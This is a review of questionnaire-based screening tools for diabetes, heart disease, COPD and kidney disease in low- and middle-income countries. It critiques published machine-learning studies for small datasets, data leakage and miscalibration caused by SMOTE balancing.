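The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) estimates a person's chance of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. It has eight inputs, listed in *Comparative performance of FINDRISC and IDRS in screening for type 2 diabetes*. The Community-Based Assessment Checklist (CBAC), which frontline health workers use in India's national screening programme, has six inputs. A CBAC score above 4 indicates a higher risk of chronic disease in general, which helps explain why the checklist includes tobacco and alcohol use.

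| Input | IDRS | FINDRISC | CBAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Family history | Diabetes | Diabetes | High blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease |
| BMI | – | Yes | – |
| Fruit and vegetables | – | Yes | – |
| High blood pressure or medicine for it | – | Yes | – |
| Past high blood sugar | – | Yes | – |
| Smoking | – | – | Yes |
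| Alcohol | – | – | Yes |

Some of these differences reflect local conditions. Mohan and colleagues left diet out of IDRS because portion sizes are hard to compare across India's cultures and income groups. They also left out use of blood-pressure medicine because fewer than half of Indians with known hypertension were taking any.

Age is the most widely used input. Christakis, Saliari and colleagues (2026), in *Screening Tools for Early Identification of Adults at High Risk*, reviewed 58 diabetes tools and found age in all of them, a measure of obesity in 54 and family history of diabetes in 44. This reliance on age is a weakness when screening young people. The Yemeni university students in the comparison of FINDRISC and IDRS were all under 35, so they all scored 0 for age on IDRS, and only waist size, activity and family history could separate their scores.

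### The two Indian scores in rural Jodhpur

*Recalibrating the Non-Communicable Diseases risk prediction tools for the rural population* (Gupta, Raghav and colleagues, 2022) compared IDRS and CBAC among 942 adults aged 30 or over at three rural health centres in Jodhpur, western India. Participants were patients seeking any kind of treatment or people accompanying them. The study excluded pregnant women and anyone already diagnosed with diabetes or hypertension.

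Staff first measured each person's glucose from a finger prick, whatever the time of day. They asked the 223 people with a reading above 140 mg/dL to come back the next morning after fasting for at least eight hours, and 200 did. Those with a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more counted as having diabetes, and they made up 9.2% of participants, excluding the 23 who did not return.

The study's diabetes labels have some of the usual weaknesses. Staff gave no second test to people with a first reading of 140 or less, so the study counted them all as free of diabetes, including any who had high HbA1c or whose glucose would have risen sharply after a sugary drink. Nobody repeated the fasting test, and staff used a glucometer, which the guideline by Bajaj advises against for diagnosis. However, the first glucose reading, not the questionnaires, decided who had the second test, so the design should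 not inflate the questionnaires' sensitivity as testing only the people they flagged would. The same label errors affect every tool in the comparison.

| Tool | AUC for diabetes (95% confidence interval) | AUC for high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| IDRS | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) | 0.66 |
| CBAC | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.63 |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 0.59 (0.53–0.66) | 0.61 |
| Waist | 0.58 (0.51–0.65) | 0.64 |
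| BMI | 0.55 (0.48–0.61) | 0.64 |

IDRS ranked people best, but the study found only about 85 people with diabetes, so the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The interval for BMI includes 0.5, so BMI alone may have been no better than guessing. CBAC uses six inputs but did no better than waist-to-hip ratio, which needs only a tape measure.

The scores are less impressive at particular cut-offs than their AUCs may suggest. An IDRS of 60 or more flagged 47% of participants and 67% of those with diabetes. Testing the same number of participants at random would find about 47% of the cases, so the score added about 20 percentage points. A CBAC score above 4 flagged 29% of participants and 39% of those with diabetes, a gain of only about 10 points over random testing.

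Gupta and colleagues recommend lowering the IDRS cut-off to 50 in rural India, which raised sensitivity to 89%. At that cut-off, 70% of participants screened positive, so a health centre would avoid only three in every ten glucose tests. They conclude that IDRS is a useful screening tool, but in a clinic that has enough strips, these figures are a weak argument for using it instead of testing everyone.

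IDRS also ranked people by blood pressure slightly better than by diabetes, although Mohan and colleagues built it only for diabetes. Age, waist size and inactivity are associated with several chronic diseases, so a high score is a reason to check for more than one of them but gives little information about which one a person has.

### Weight cut-offs in 57 countries

BMI is the simplest stand-in for a glucose test, since it needs only scales and a height measure. *Body-mass index and diabetes risk in 57 low-income and middle-income countries* (Teufel, Seiglie and colleagues, 2021) pooled national surveys of 685,616 adults aged 25 or older. Of these adults, 9.3% had diabetes, defined as a blood result over the WHO threshold or use of medicine for the disease. After adjustment for age, people with a BMI of 23 to 24.9 had a more than 40% higher risk of diabetes than those with a BMI of 18.5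 to 22.9, although both groups are below the usual overweight limit of 25.

For each region and sex, the table gives the BMI cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, along with the results of using the standard cut-off of 25.

| Region and sex | Best BMI cut-off | AUC | Sensitivity at BMI 25 | Specificity at BMI 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, south and southeast Asia, women | 23.9 | 0.65 | 51% | 71% |
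| East, south and southeast Asia, men | 23.8 | 0.66 | 42% | 80% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, women | 27.3 | 0.68 | 70% | 58% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, men | 25.4 | 0.68 | 52% | 76% |
| Middle East and north Africa, women | 28.3 | 0.61 | 83% | 30% |
| Middle East and north Africa, men | 24.2 | 0.60 | 73% | 40% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean, women | 28.3 | 0.59 | 81% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean, men | 25.3 | 0.63 | 78% | 41% |
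| Europe and central Asia, women | 28.0 | 0.68 | 87% | 33% |
| Europe and central Asia, men | 27.6 | 0.67 | 82% | 37% |
| Oceania, women | 25.2 | 0.55 | 86% | 23% |
| Oceania, men | 28.1 | 0.56 | 76% | 31% |

In Asia, a body-mass index (BMI) cut-off of 25 would miss more than half of the men with diabetes, and a cut-off of 30 would miss more than 90%. In the Middle East and north Africa, a cut-off of 25 would flag 83% of women with diabetes, but also 70% of those without it, because so many women there are overweight. The best cut-off therefore depends on both how much people in a region weigh and how weight affects their risk.

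A regional cut-off balances missed cases and false alarms better, but it doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of people's BMIs. No group in the table has an AUC above 0.68. The best cut-offs are chosen as if a missed case and a false alarm were equally serious, but a health ministry may weigh them differently.

The pooled AUCs for Asia (0.65 and 0.66) are higher than the 0.55 for BMI in Jodhpur. The difference may be partly chance, because Jodhpur had few cases. It may also arise because the national surveys included people with a diagnosis, while Gupta and colleagues excluded them. Doctors test overweight patients more often, so the people who remain undiagnosed are likely to be thinner. However, when Teufel and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without people on diabetes medicine, the association between BMI and diabetes remained similar.

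The risk of diabetes rises only gradually with body mass index (BMI). *Body Mass Index and Diabetes in Asia* pooled data on more than 900,000 adults in 18 studies and compared each BMI group with people whose BMI was between 22.5 and 24.9. The odds of self-reported diabetes were 0.58 times as high in people with a BMI below 15 and 2.23 times as high in those with a BMI of 35 or more. If 4% of the comparison group had diabetes, 2.4% of the thinnest group and 8.5% of the heaviest would have it. Most people fall between these extremes, so BMI changes their estimated risk even less.

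### Lean people with diabetes

People who have diabetes without being overweight are the hardest for a tool that relies on body size to detect, and they are common. *Socioeconomic gradient of lean diabetes in India* reports that in the country's 2019–21 national survey, 28% of women and 31% of men with diabetes had a BMI below 23, and about 4% of each group were underweight. Among men with diabetes, 11.5% were underweight in the poorest fifth of households, compared with 2.4% in the richest, so screening by weight would miss poor people more often than rich ones.

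The pattern extends beyond India to parts of Africa. *Current Knowledge on the Pathophysiology of Lean/Normal-Weight Type 2 Diabetes* cites a study in Zambia and the Western Cape of South Africa in which two-thirds of people with type 2 diabetes were underweight or of normal weight. *Incident type 2 diabetes and its risk factors in men and women*, which followed adults aged 40 to 60 in four African countries, found that people in west Africa developed diabetes at lower BMIs than people in eastern or southern Africa.

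One explanation is that BMI is a poor measure of body fat. Bajaj's guideline describes a "thin-fat" body type in India, in which a person of normal weight has little muscle and a lot of abdominal fat. A tape measure can identify many of these people, which is a good reason for IDRS to use waist size instead of BMI.

Other lean people have little excess fat anywhere. *Is gestational diabetes mellitus in lean women a distinct entity* describes a study in Vellore, southern India, that compared thin people with diabetes to people with other forms of the disease. The study excluded participants with signs of type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and those with rare single-gene forms. The thin participants released much less insulin than people with ordinary type 2 diabetes but were less resistant to it. Their illness came mainly from a shortage of insulin,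 which a waist measurement cannot detect.

Some of the other questions also work less well for lean people. *Clinical Features, Biochemical Profile, and Response to Standard Treatment*, a study of 12,069 Indian patients with type 2 diabetes, found that lean patients were less likely to have high blood pressure or a family history of diabetes. A lean person can therefore score low on several inputs at once. On IDRS, someone with a small waist and no parent with diabetes can reach 60 only if they are at least 50, take no regular exercise and have sedentary work. A thin 45-year-old labourer who has no parent with diabetes and does no other exercise scores 40, and would not get a blood test even at the lower cut-off of 50 that Gupta and colleagues propose.

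Diabetes may also hide its link to weight, because untreated high blood sugar causes weight loss. Someone who became ill while overweight may be thin by the time a health worker measures them.

### High blood pressure that nobody has measured

Answers to questions about past diagnoses depend on whether the person has seen a health worker. FINDRISC has two such inputs, high blood pressure and past high blood sugar. A person who has never had a glucose test will answer "no" to the second question even if they have diabetes, although a screening tool should identify people with undiagnosed diabetes.

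The Jodhpur study shows that people who report no history of hypertension can still have high blood pressure. None of its 942 participants had been diagnosed with hypertension, so all of them would have reported no history of it, but 25.7% had a reading of 140/90 mmHg or more. Staff took both readings one minute apart on the same day, so a second visit would probably have reduced this share, but it would have remained large.

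Suppose that 300 of 1,000 adults have high blood pressure but only 150 know it. Diabetes affects 14% of people with high blood pressure and 7% of the rest, which is 42 and 49 cases. If awareness of blood pressure is unrelated to diabetes, 21 of the 150 people who report high blood pressure have diabetes (14%), as do 70 of the 850 who don't report it (8.2%). A model trained on these answers would give a risk of 8.2% to the 150 people who have high blood pressure without knowing it, although their true risk is 14%. Testing everyone with a high reading for diabetes would find 42 cases, compared with 21 if a clinic tested only people who reported high blood pressure.

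Measuring blood pressure avoids this error, and most clinics own a cuff. *Findings from Community-Based Screenings for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Hill, Peer and colleagues, 2020) describes screening in Cape Town with the African Diabetes Risk Score, which combines age, waist circumference and hypertension. Fieldworkers took three blood-pressure readings from each person instead of relying on memory. They flagged 354 of 843 adults without known diabetes, and 10% of the 316 who came for a glucose test had the disease. Only flagged people were tested, so the study could not show how many cases the score had missed. Most participants had volunteered for screening, and 74% of those tested were obese, so the score may perform differently in the general population.

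### Heart disease with and without a cholesterol test

Cardiovascular risk charts lose less accuracy than diabetes scores when clinics leave out a laboratory test. Diabetes is defined by high blood glucose, and a questionnaire has to predict the disease without measuring it. Cholesterol is only one of several contributors to heart attack and stroke, and a chart without it can still use measured blood pressure.

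In *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* (2019), Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues built two versions of the charts for WHO, using data from 85 long-term studies. Of the 376,177 participants, 19,333 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The laboratory version includes diabetes and total cholesterol, and the other replaces both with BMI. They adjusted both to the rates of heart disease and stroke in 21 world regions.

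Kaptoge and colleagues measured accuracy with the C-index, which is similar to the AUC and gives the chance that the model correctly identifies which of two people will have a heart attack or stroke first. It ranged from 0.666 with the non-laboratory chart in men to 0.757 with the laboratory chart in women. The gap of 0.09 is an upper limit on the benefit of the laboratory tests, because the two figures differ in sex as well as chart. Almost nine in ten participants came from Europe or North America.

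Later studies applied both charts to the same people. *Comparison of WHO laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based CVD risk charts among hypertensive adults* covered 319 patients in Ghana and Nigeria. The median ten-year risk was 7% with either chart, and the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. *Laboratory-based versus non-laboratory-based World Health Organization risk equations* found substantial agreement between the charts in Iran. It cites a similar result from a national sample in Peru, reported in *Agreement between the laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO cardiovascular risk charts* (Guzman-Vilca, Quispe-Villegas and colleagues, 2022).

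Agreement between the charts is much weaker among the people who most need treatment. *WHO Non-Lab-Based CVD Risk Assessment*, a study of 1,018 people in northern India, found that the laboratory and non-laboratory charts put 83.3% of participants in the same risk band, but most of those people had a low risk on both. The laboratory chart gave 60 people a risk of 10% or more, and the non-laboratory chart put 28 of them below 10%. It also put 30 people at 10% or more whom the laboratory chart put below that level. These disagreements nearly cancelled out, so the totals were almost identical (60 and 62). The laboratory chart is also an imperfect standard, since the study did not follow participants to see who had a heart attack.

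The choice of model can affect a patient's predicted risk more than the cholesterol test does. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions* applied three widely used models to 86,430 adults in 53 countries. The average predicted ten-year risk was 7.75% with the WHO model, 3.72% with the European SCORE2 and 12.42% with the American Framingham model. The models predict somewhat different sets of events, but a nurse who compared them would see very different risks for the same patient.

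### Lung disease and questions about symptoms

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting narrowing of the airways, usually from years of breathing tobacco smoke or smoke from cooking fires. The reference test is spirometry, in which a person blows as hard as possible into a device that records how much air comes out and how fast. Unlike undiagnosed diabetes, COPD often causes symptoms that people can report in a questionnaire, such as breathlessness and a long-lasting cough.

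Siddharthan, Pollard and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminative Accuracy of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Screening Instruments*, tested three questionnaires in a semiurban part of Nepal, Lima in Peru, and rural Uganda. They invited a random sample of people aged 40 or over, with or without symptoms. Staff also used a handheld meter to measure peak flow, the highest speed at which a person can blow out air, and checked the results against spirometry.

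According to HCPLive, the questionnaires' sensitivity ranged from about 35% to 64%, depending on the questionnaire and the country. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of people with COPD were missed. But the questionnaires were quick and easy to use. All three together took an average of 7.6 minutes, and 99.5% of the data were complete.

According to *Understanding the Risk Factors, Burden, and Interventions for Chronic Respiratory Diseases*, the people whom the questionnaires wrongly flagged as having COPD typically had a history of asthma or chronic bronchitis and were breathing smoke from wood or other plant fuels. These conditions cause many of the same symptoms as COPD, so a question about coughing cannot tell them apart. The review also notes that many of the people with COPD had severely narrowed airways and most did not know they had the disease.

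In Mexico, *CAPTURE and PUMA as Case-Finding Tools in Patients at Risk of COPD* found two questionnaires moderately accurate among people who attended COPD campaigns. People who attend these campaigns may be more aware of their breathing problems than a random sample, which would make a symptom questionnaire look more accurate.

### What sets the ceiling on accuracy

The main limit is that people with and without a disease give similar answers. Many older people with a large waist have normal blood sugar, and many younger people with a small waist have diabetes. A model can rank people well only if the two groups' scores are far apart.

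The AUC determines how much the scores of people with and without the disease overlap, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. When the averages of the two curves are d standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures the width of a curve), AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.70, about that of IDRS in Chennai, corresponds to a d of 0.74, and the two curves share 71% of their area. An AUC of 0.90 requires a d of 1.81, which reduces the overlap to 36%.

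The same model shows why adding questions helps so little. If two inputs are independent of each other within each group, their squared distances add up. Raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.80 requires d² to grow from 0.55 to 1.42, so the new input would need a d of 0.93. On its own, that input would have an AUC of about 0.74, higher than that of the existing score. In practice, a new question usually adds even less because it overlaps with the old ones. For example, older people tend to be less active and to have larger waists.

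More complex models do not remove this limit. *Exploration of Machine Learning and Statistical Techniques* (Birk, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2021) used data on 5,655 adults in villages near Hyderabad, India, to estimate who had a fasting glucose of 100 mg/dL or more, which includes people with prediabetes. The inputs included age, sex, tobacco, alcohol, inactivity and answers to a 98-item food questionnaire. Ordinary logistic regression, a version that drops weak inputs and a random forest, which combines 500 decision trees, all had an AUC a little above 0.70. A regression that allowed for similarities within families did best, at 0.72. The test group had only about 260 people, one from each family held back for testing, so the differences between the models could easily be chance. Even so, the random forest could have used complicated combinations of answers if they had been informative,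 and it gained no clear advantage.

The answers are also imprecise. Two people who both say they exercise regularly may differ greatly in how much they do, and IDRS gives a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old the same score for age. More detailed questions and unrounded coefficients would recover some of this information, but they would make the tool slower to use. Errors in the labels further limit how accurate a model can appear, since its predictions cannot match both fasting glucose and HbA1c when the two tests identify different people.

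Some published figures are far above 0.70. The 58 tools that Christakis and colleagues reviewed had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.92. But some of those tools use fasting glucose or other blood tests, and the review excluded studies that tested an existing tool on a new population. So its upper figures are a poor guide to what a health worker can achieve with a questionnaire and a tape measure.

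## Small datasets and inflated accuracy

Many of the highest published accuracy figures come from datasets of a few hundred people. With few records, a model can pick up patterns that exist only in those people, and a test on a few dozen of them gives only a rough estimate of its accuracy. Researchers can also easily miss a flaw in the data, such as a group of patients lost during cleaning or an input that already contains the diagnosis.

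### How much 284 records can measure

Sarker, Moriyama and colleagues (2021), in *Community-based screening to determine the prevalence, health and nutritional status*, drew a random sample of adults in Mirzapur, a rural and peri-urban sub-district of Bangladesh. They measured creatinine and urine albumin in 872 people and asked those with an abnormal result to repeat the test after three months, as the definition of CKD requires. Of the 262 people retested, 70 no longer met the criteria. The other 192, or 22.0% of the sample, had CKD. These labels are better than most, because a single test would have added more than a third to the number of cases.

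Kabir, Munira and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Based Early-Stage Chronic Kidney Disease Screening using Explainable Machine Learning*, used this survey to build models that detect stages 1 to 3 of the disease, when it seldom causes symptoms. They removed the six people in stages 4 and 5 and every record with a missing value, which left 284 people, 112 of them with the disease.

Researchers often train a model on 80% of the records and test it on the other 20%, as *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) did with the Mirzapur dataset. That test set has about 57 people, of whom 22 have CKD, so each missed case lowers measured sensitivity by about 4.5 percentage points. If a model's true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 22), or 8.5 points. The measured sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 63% to 97%.

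Kabir and Munira repeated the split five times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance in any one split. But the five test sets overlap and together contain only about 75 different people with CKD. The scores also varied widely between splits. A small neural network trained on 32 records had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points.

Cross-validation uses the data more fully. Researchers divide the records into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until they have tested on every part. All 112 people with CKD then count towards the result, and the standard error at 80% sensitivity falls to 3.8 points. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, researchers need about 246 people with the disease. In Mirzapur, they would need a test sample of about 1,100 adults, more than the whole survey. For undiagnosed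 diabetes, which affects about 5% of adults in LMICs, they would need about 5,000.

Building a model also takes more people than many datasets contain. An old rule of thumb asks for ten cases for every coefficient that the software estimates. Statisticians have since derived more precise criteria, and one of them gives the minimum number of people, n, as:

n = k / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here k is the number of coefficients and R² measures how much of the difference between ill and healthy people the inputs explain. S, which researchers usually set to 0.9, is the share of each input's apparent effect that should still hold in new people. For a model with an AUC of 0.80 and a disease that affects 39% of the sample, as in the Mirzapur file, R² is about 0.25 and the formula requires 31 people per coefficient.

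The file has 24 inputs, but some, such as age group, have several categories, so a regression on all of them needs 31 coefficients. The formula gives a minimum of about 950 people for that many, and the file is large enough for about nine coefficients. Choosing a few inputs first does not solve the problem if they are chosen using the same data, because any of the inputs could look useful by chance. Sarker and colleagues had planned their sample to estimate how common CKD is to within 4 percentage points, not to fit a regression.

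### The older people who disappeared

In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira calculated how much each input raised the risk of CKD and noted "perfect separation" for two of them, meaning that a characteristic occurs only in people with CKD or only in people without it. In the Mirzapur file, everyone aged 60 or older has CKD, as does everyone with red blood cells in their urine. Ordinary regression cannot estimate such an effect because the estimate grows without limit, so Kabir and Munira used a version that keeps it finite.

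The original survey shows that this pattern is not real. The table compares the survey with the file.

| | Survey, CKD | Survey, no CKD | File, CKD | File, no CKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 192 | 680 | 112 | 172 |
| Aged 60 or older | 89 | 104 | 49 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 133 (69%) | 222 (33%) | 75 (67%) | 20 (12%) |
| Diabetes | 61 (32%) | 86 (13%) | 30 (27%) | 24 (14%) |

Sarker and colleagues examined 104 people aged 60 or older who did not have CKD, but the file lists nobody in that age group without CKD. The file's age groups overlap at exactly 60, which could explain a few of the missing people but not all of them. About a quarter of the records without CKD remained after cleaning. If the losses had been random, about 26 of the 104 would have remained, and the chance of losing all of them would have been less than one in a trillion.

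The chance of losing a record must therefore have depended on both age and diagnosis, since 49 older people with CKD are still in the file. Perhaps staff left one question or test blank for most older people who seemed healthy, or an error in preparing the data removed their records. The data on red blood cells in urine raise the same doubt. The survey found that the odds of CKD were about three times as high in people with these cells, which is possible only if some people without CKD had them too.

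This gap makes CKD look much easier to detect. Everyone aged 60 or older in the file has the disease, compared with only 46% of that age group in the survey. The simplest model that Kabir and colleagues built without laboratory inputs uses only two inputs, high blood pressure and being 60 or older. It had a balanced accuracy of 83.5% and a sensitivity of 78.6%, which implies a specificity of 88.4%. These figures match those of a rule that flags anyone with either characteristic. The rule's only false alarms are the 20 people without CKD who have high blood pressure.

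In the full survey, the same rule would wrongly flag at least 222 of the 680 people without CKD, and as many as 326 if none of the older people among them had high blood pressure. Its specificity would therefore be between 52% and 67%. If its sensitivity stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would fall to between 65% and 73%.

The best model that Kabir and colleagues count as free of pathology tests had a balanced accuracy of 89.2%. Its six inputs were high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, short sleep and two age groups. But the survey identified anaemia by measuring haemoglobin and some of the diabetes by measuring fasting glucose, so a health worker with only a questionnaire and a tape measure could not fill in all six.

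They also tested five older risk scores on the same dataset and found balanced accuracies of 76–81%, at least eight points below the new models. This gap is a poor guide to which tool is better, because the new models could learn that everyone over 60 in this dataset is ill. Researchers in the United States, Thailand, South Korea and England had built the older scores using data from other people.

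Choosing among many models further inflates accuracy estimates. Kabir and colleagues picked the best inputs using all 284 records before they began cross-validation, so the people in each test part had already influenced the model. They tuned each model's settings without this problem. A model with all 24 inputs, which needed no selection, had a balanced accuracy of 84.5%.

They also tried 12 types of model on more than 30 sets of inputs and highlighted the highest score. If ten models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Scores from the same 284 people tend to rise and fall together, so the bias here is probably smaller, but it still inflates the highest score.

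### Inputs that contain the answer

Data leakage happens when a model has information about the answer that it would not have in real use. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) distinguishes three types of input that leak such information.

Direct leakage occurs when a model's inputs include a measurement that defines the disease, such as creatinine or urine albumin for CKD. The model can then reproduce the diagnostic rule, which a clinic with the same results could apply without the model.

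Proxy leakage is the use of a measurement that is not part of the disease's definition but closely tracks one that is. Hossain and colleagues count an input as a full proxy if its correlation with a diagnostic test is at least 0.85, or if it reflects the same kidney function. One example is blood urea, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly.

Temporal leakage is the use of information from after the diagnosis, such as dialysis or a medicine prescribed because of the disease. A model that relied on this information would find these patients easily, but it could not find people with undiagnosed disease.

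Leakage is common in CKD research. Kabir and colleagues list 19 earlier machine-learning studies, 13 of which used creatinine or estimated kidney function as an input. Leakage can also persist after researchers try to remove it. *From Many to Meaningful* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) states that urine albumin was excluded from all its datasets, but its list of inputs for an Indian hospital dataset still includes it.

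Hossain and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and scored them for leakage, giving 2 points for direct leakage, up to 2 for proxy leakage and 2 for temporal leakage. The 14 studies that scored 3 or more had a mean accuracy of 95.48%, compared with 80.16% for the other five. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the difference is between 6 and 24 percentage points.

This comparison cannot show that leakage caused the whole difference. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same Indian hospital dataset, and none of the low-leakage studies did, so the two groups also differed in their patients. One of the five low-leakage studies scored only 2 points even though it used the ratio of albumin to creatinine in urine, which is itself a diagnostic test. No study scored any points for temporal leakage, but most of the datasets recorded each patient only once and had no dates, so Hossain and colleagues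 could not have detected it.

They also ran an experiment in which they trained four models with and without leaking inputs.

| Model | Accuracy without leaking inputs | Accuracy with proxies | Accuracy with diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.50% | 97.50% | 98.75% |
| AdaBoost | 92.50% | 97.50% | 100% |

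Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1.25%, which is consistent with a test set of 80 people, a fifth of the Indian hospital dataset. If so, adding the diagnostic tests led the models to classify only one to six more patients correctly. The models were already more than 90% accurate without those tests, so leakage explains only a small part of the high scores on this dataset.

Overlap between inputs and diagnosis also seems to matter less in research on prediabetes. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and confirmed that three used a blood sugar test both as an input and to define the condition. Excluding these three lowered the median AUC only from 0.821 to 0.813. However, many of the remaining models used other blood tests, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a questionnaire would work.

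### Very ill patients and healthy people

The Indian hospital dataset, which researchers download from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has 400 patients from a two-month period, 250 with CKD and 150 without. It is the most common dataset in the field, used by 12 of the 19 earlier studies that Kabir and colleagues list. It does not record disease stage.

Models probably do so well on this dataset because its inputs record typical effects of advanced kidney disease, including low haemoglobin, anaemia, swollen feet and poor appetite. Failing kidneys produce less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell growth, retain fluid and let waste build up in the blood. Patients with these effects are easy to distinguish from people with healthy kidneys. But people with early CKD often have none of them, and people without CKD can have anaemia or swollen feet for other reasons.

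In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the same test can have an AUC of 0.98 or 0.64, depending on whom a study recruits. The AUC is 0.98 if the average score of very ill patients is three standard deviations from that of healthy people, and 0.64 if early disease moves the average by only half a standard deviation.

In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira gave a few labelled records to TabPFN, a neural network designed for small tables of data. With 32 records from the hospital dataset, its balanced accuracy was 94%. It used only age, high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and red blood cells in the urine, so neither creatinine nor albumin can explain the result. With 32 records from Mirzapur and a slightly longer list of inputs, it reached 82%, even though that dataset is missing older people, which makes it easier to classify than the real population. Both datasets are small, but 32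 records are enough to learn to separate two groups that barely overlap.

A high score on the hospital dataset does not help a community health worker decide who needs a kidney test. The worker would visit mostly people without symptoms, and far fewer of them would have CKD than the 62.5% in the dataset.

### The Ghana diabetes model

In *Improving Type 2 Diabetes Prediction*, Adda (2025) took care to avoid direct leakage. The data came from 2,010 adults aged 40 to 60 in the Kassena-Nankana districts of northern Ghana. Of the 1,892 with complete records, 183 (9.7%) reported that they had diabetes or that a doctor had told them they had high blood sugar. Adda trained eight types of model, and XGBoost did best. It adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

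The AUC was 0.783 with lifestyle questions and body measurements alone, 0.845 with the full set of inputs, which adds cholesterol and other blood fats, and 0.942 when blood glucose was also included. Adda therefore left glucose out of the main model, and argues that such leakage explains the almost perfect scores in some earlier papers.

The relevant figure for a clinic without a laboratory is 0.783, which is higher than the Indian Diabetes Risk Score's 0.70 in Chennai and 0.64 in Jodhpur. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because they rely on self-report and the model may partly be detecting who has had access to care. Education was one of the inputs the model consistently relied on.

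The labels also create a risk of temporal leakage. Everyone who reported diabetes had been diagnosed before the survey, so all their inputs date from after the diagnosis. They may have changed their diet or activity on a doctor's advice, and cholesterol medicine could have lowered their blood fats. A model trained on these people learns what patients look like after treatment has begun, but a screening programme needs to find people who have not yet seen a doctor.

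The study's size also limits its precision. A test set of one fifth of the complete records contains about 37 people with diabetes. An AUC of 0.845 from such a set would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.93, which includes 0.783. Adda reports a much narrower interval, 0.812 to 0.878, about the width expected if all 183 cases had been used to calculate it.

### Synthetic patients and exaggerated risks

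A model can reach high accuracy on an uncommon disease by classifying everyone as healthy, so many researchers balance the training data with SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique). SMOTE picks a real patient with the disease, finds the most similar patients who also have it, chooses one of them at random and creates a new record somewhere on the line between the two. If one woman is 50 with a waist of 84 cm and another is 54 with a waist of 92 cm, the record halfway between them describes a 52-year-old with a waist of 88 cm.

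Adda used SMOTE to create a training set of 1,534 people with diabetes and 1,534 without. At most 183 of those with diabetes were real, so at least 88% were synthetic. The synthetic records add no information beyond what the real patients provided.

Balancing the training set raises the model's estimates of diabetes risk. Half of the people in the balanced set have diabetes, so the model gives a person with average characteristics a risk of about 50%, although their true risk is 9.7%. Balancing multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the number of healthy people per case in the original data, which is 1,709 / 183, or 9.3. The table shows the effect, assuming that the model learns the balanced data perfectly.

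| True risk | Risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 9.7% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% |

The order of the risks stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but the Brier score gets much worse. The Brier scores of Adda's eight models ranged from 0.128 (the best) to 0.223. Predicting the average risk of 9.7% for everyone would have scored 0.097 × 0.903, or 0.088. All eight models were therefore worse than a constant prediction by this measure, although Adda describes their calibration as strong.

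Balancing probably explains this result. If the scores of people with and without diabetes follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.845 and accurate risk estimates would have a Brier score of about 0.07 in this population. The same model trained on perfectly balanced data would score about 0.16. Adda's 0.128 lies between the two.

The recommended cut-off also suggests that the model overestimates risk. Adda proposes a blood test for anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, and reports that 24.4% of the people above this line had diabetes. If the model were well calibrated, the share would be above 25%, because everyone in the group would have at least that risk and many would have far more. A nurse who used this model to tell a patient "your risk is 60%" would probably be badly wrong, even if the model ranked patients well.

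Researchers can avoid the problem by training on the original data and lowering the cut-off, which also flags more cases. If they have already balanced the data, they can divide each person's predicted odds by 9.3, or adjust the risks using a separate group of people with the natural share of cases. Adda found that SMOTE raised sensitivity by 7% compared with simply copying real cases, but did not report comparing it with a lower cut-off on unbalanced data.

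The numbers are also inconsistent. Adda states that the training set was 80% of the data and that only the training set was balanced, but 80% of the 1,709 people without diabetes is 1,367, not 1,534. If the training set did contain 1,534 of them, only 175 were left for testing, about half as many as expected. This may be a reporting error, or some people may have been in both sets, which would make the accuracy look too high.

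### Machine learning compared with logistic regression

There is only weak evidence that machine learning improves on points scores derived from logistic regression when the inputs are questionnaire answers and body measurements, although most of these papers present it as an improvement. Wang and colleagues found that 17 of the 26 prediabetes studies had tried logistic regression alongside other methods, and that the gain from more complex models varied between datasets. They consider it uncertain whether such models add anything useful. Only a minority of the studies had checked calibration.

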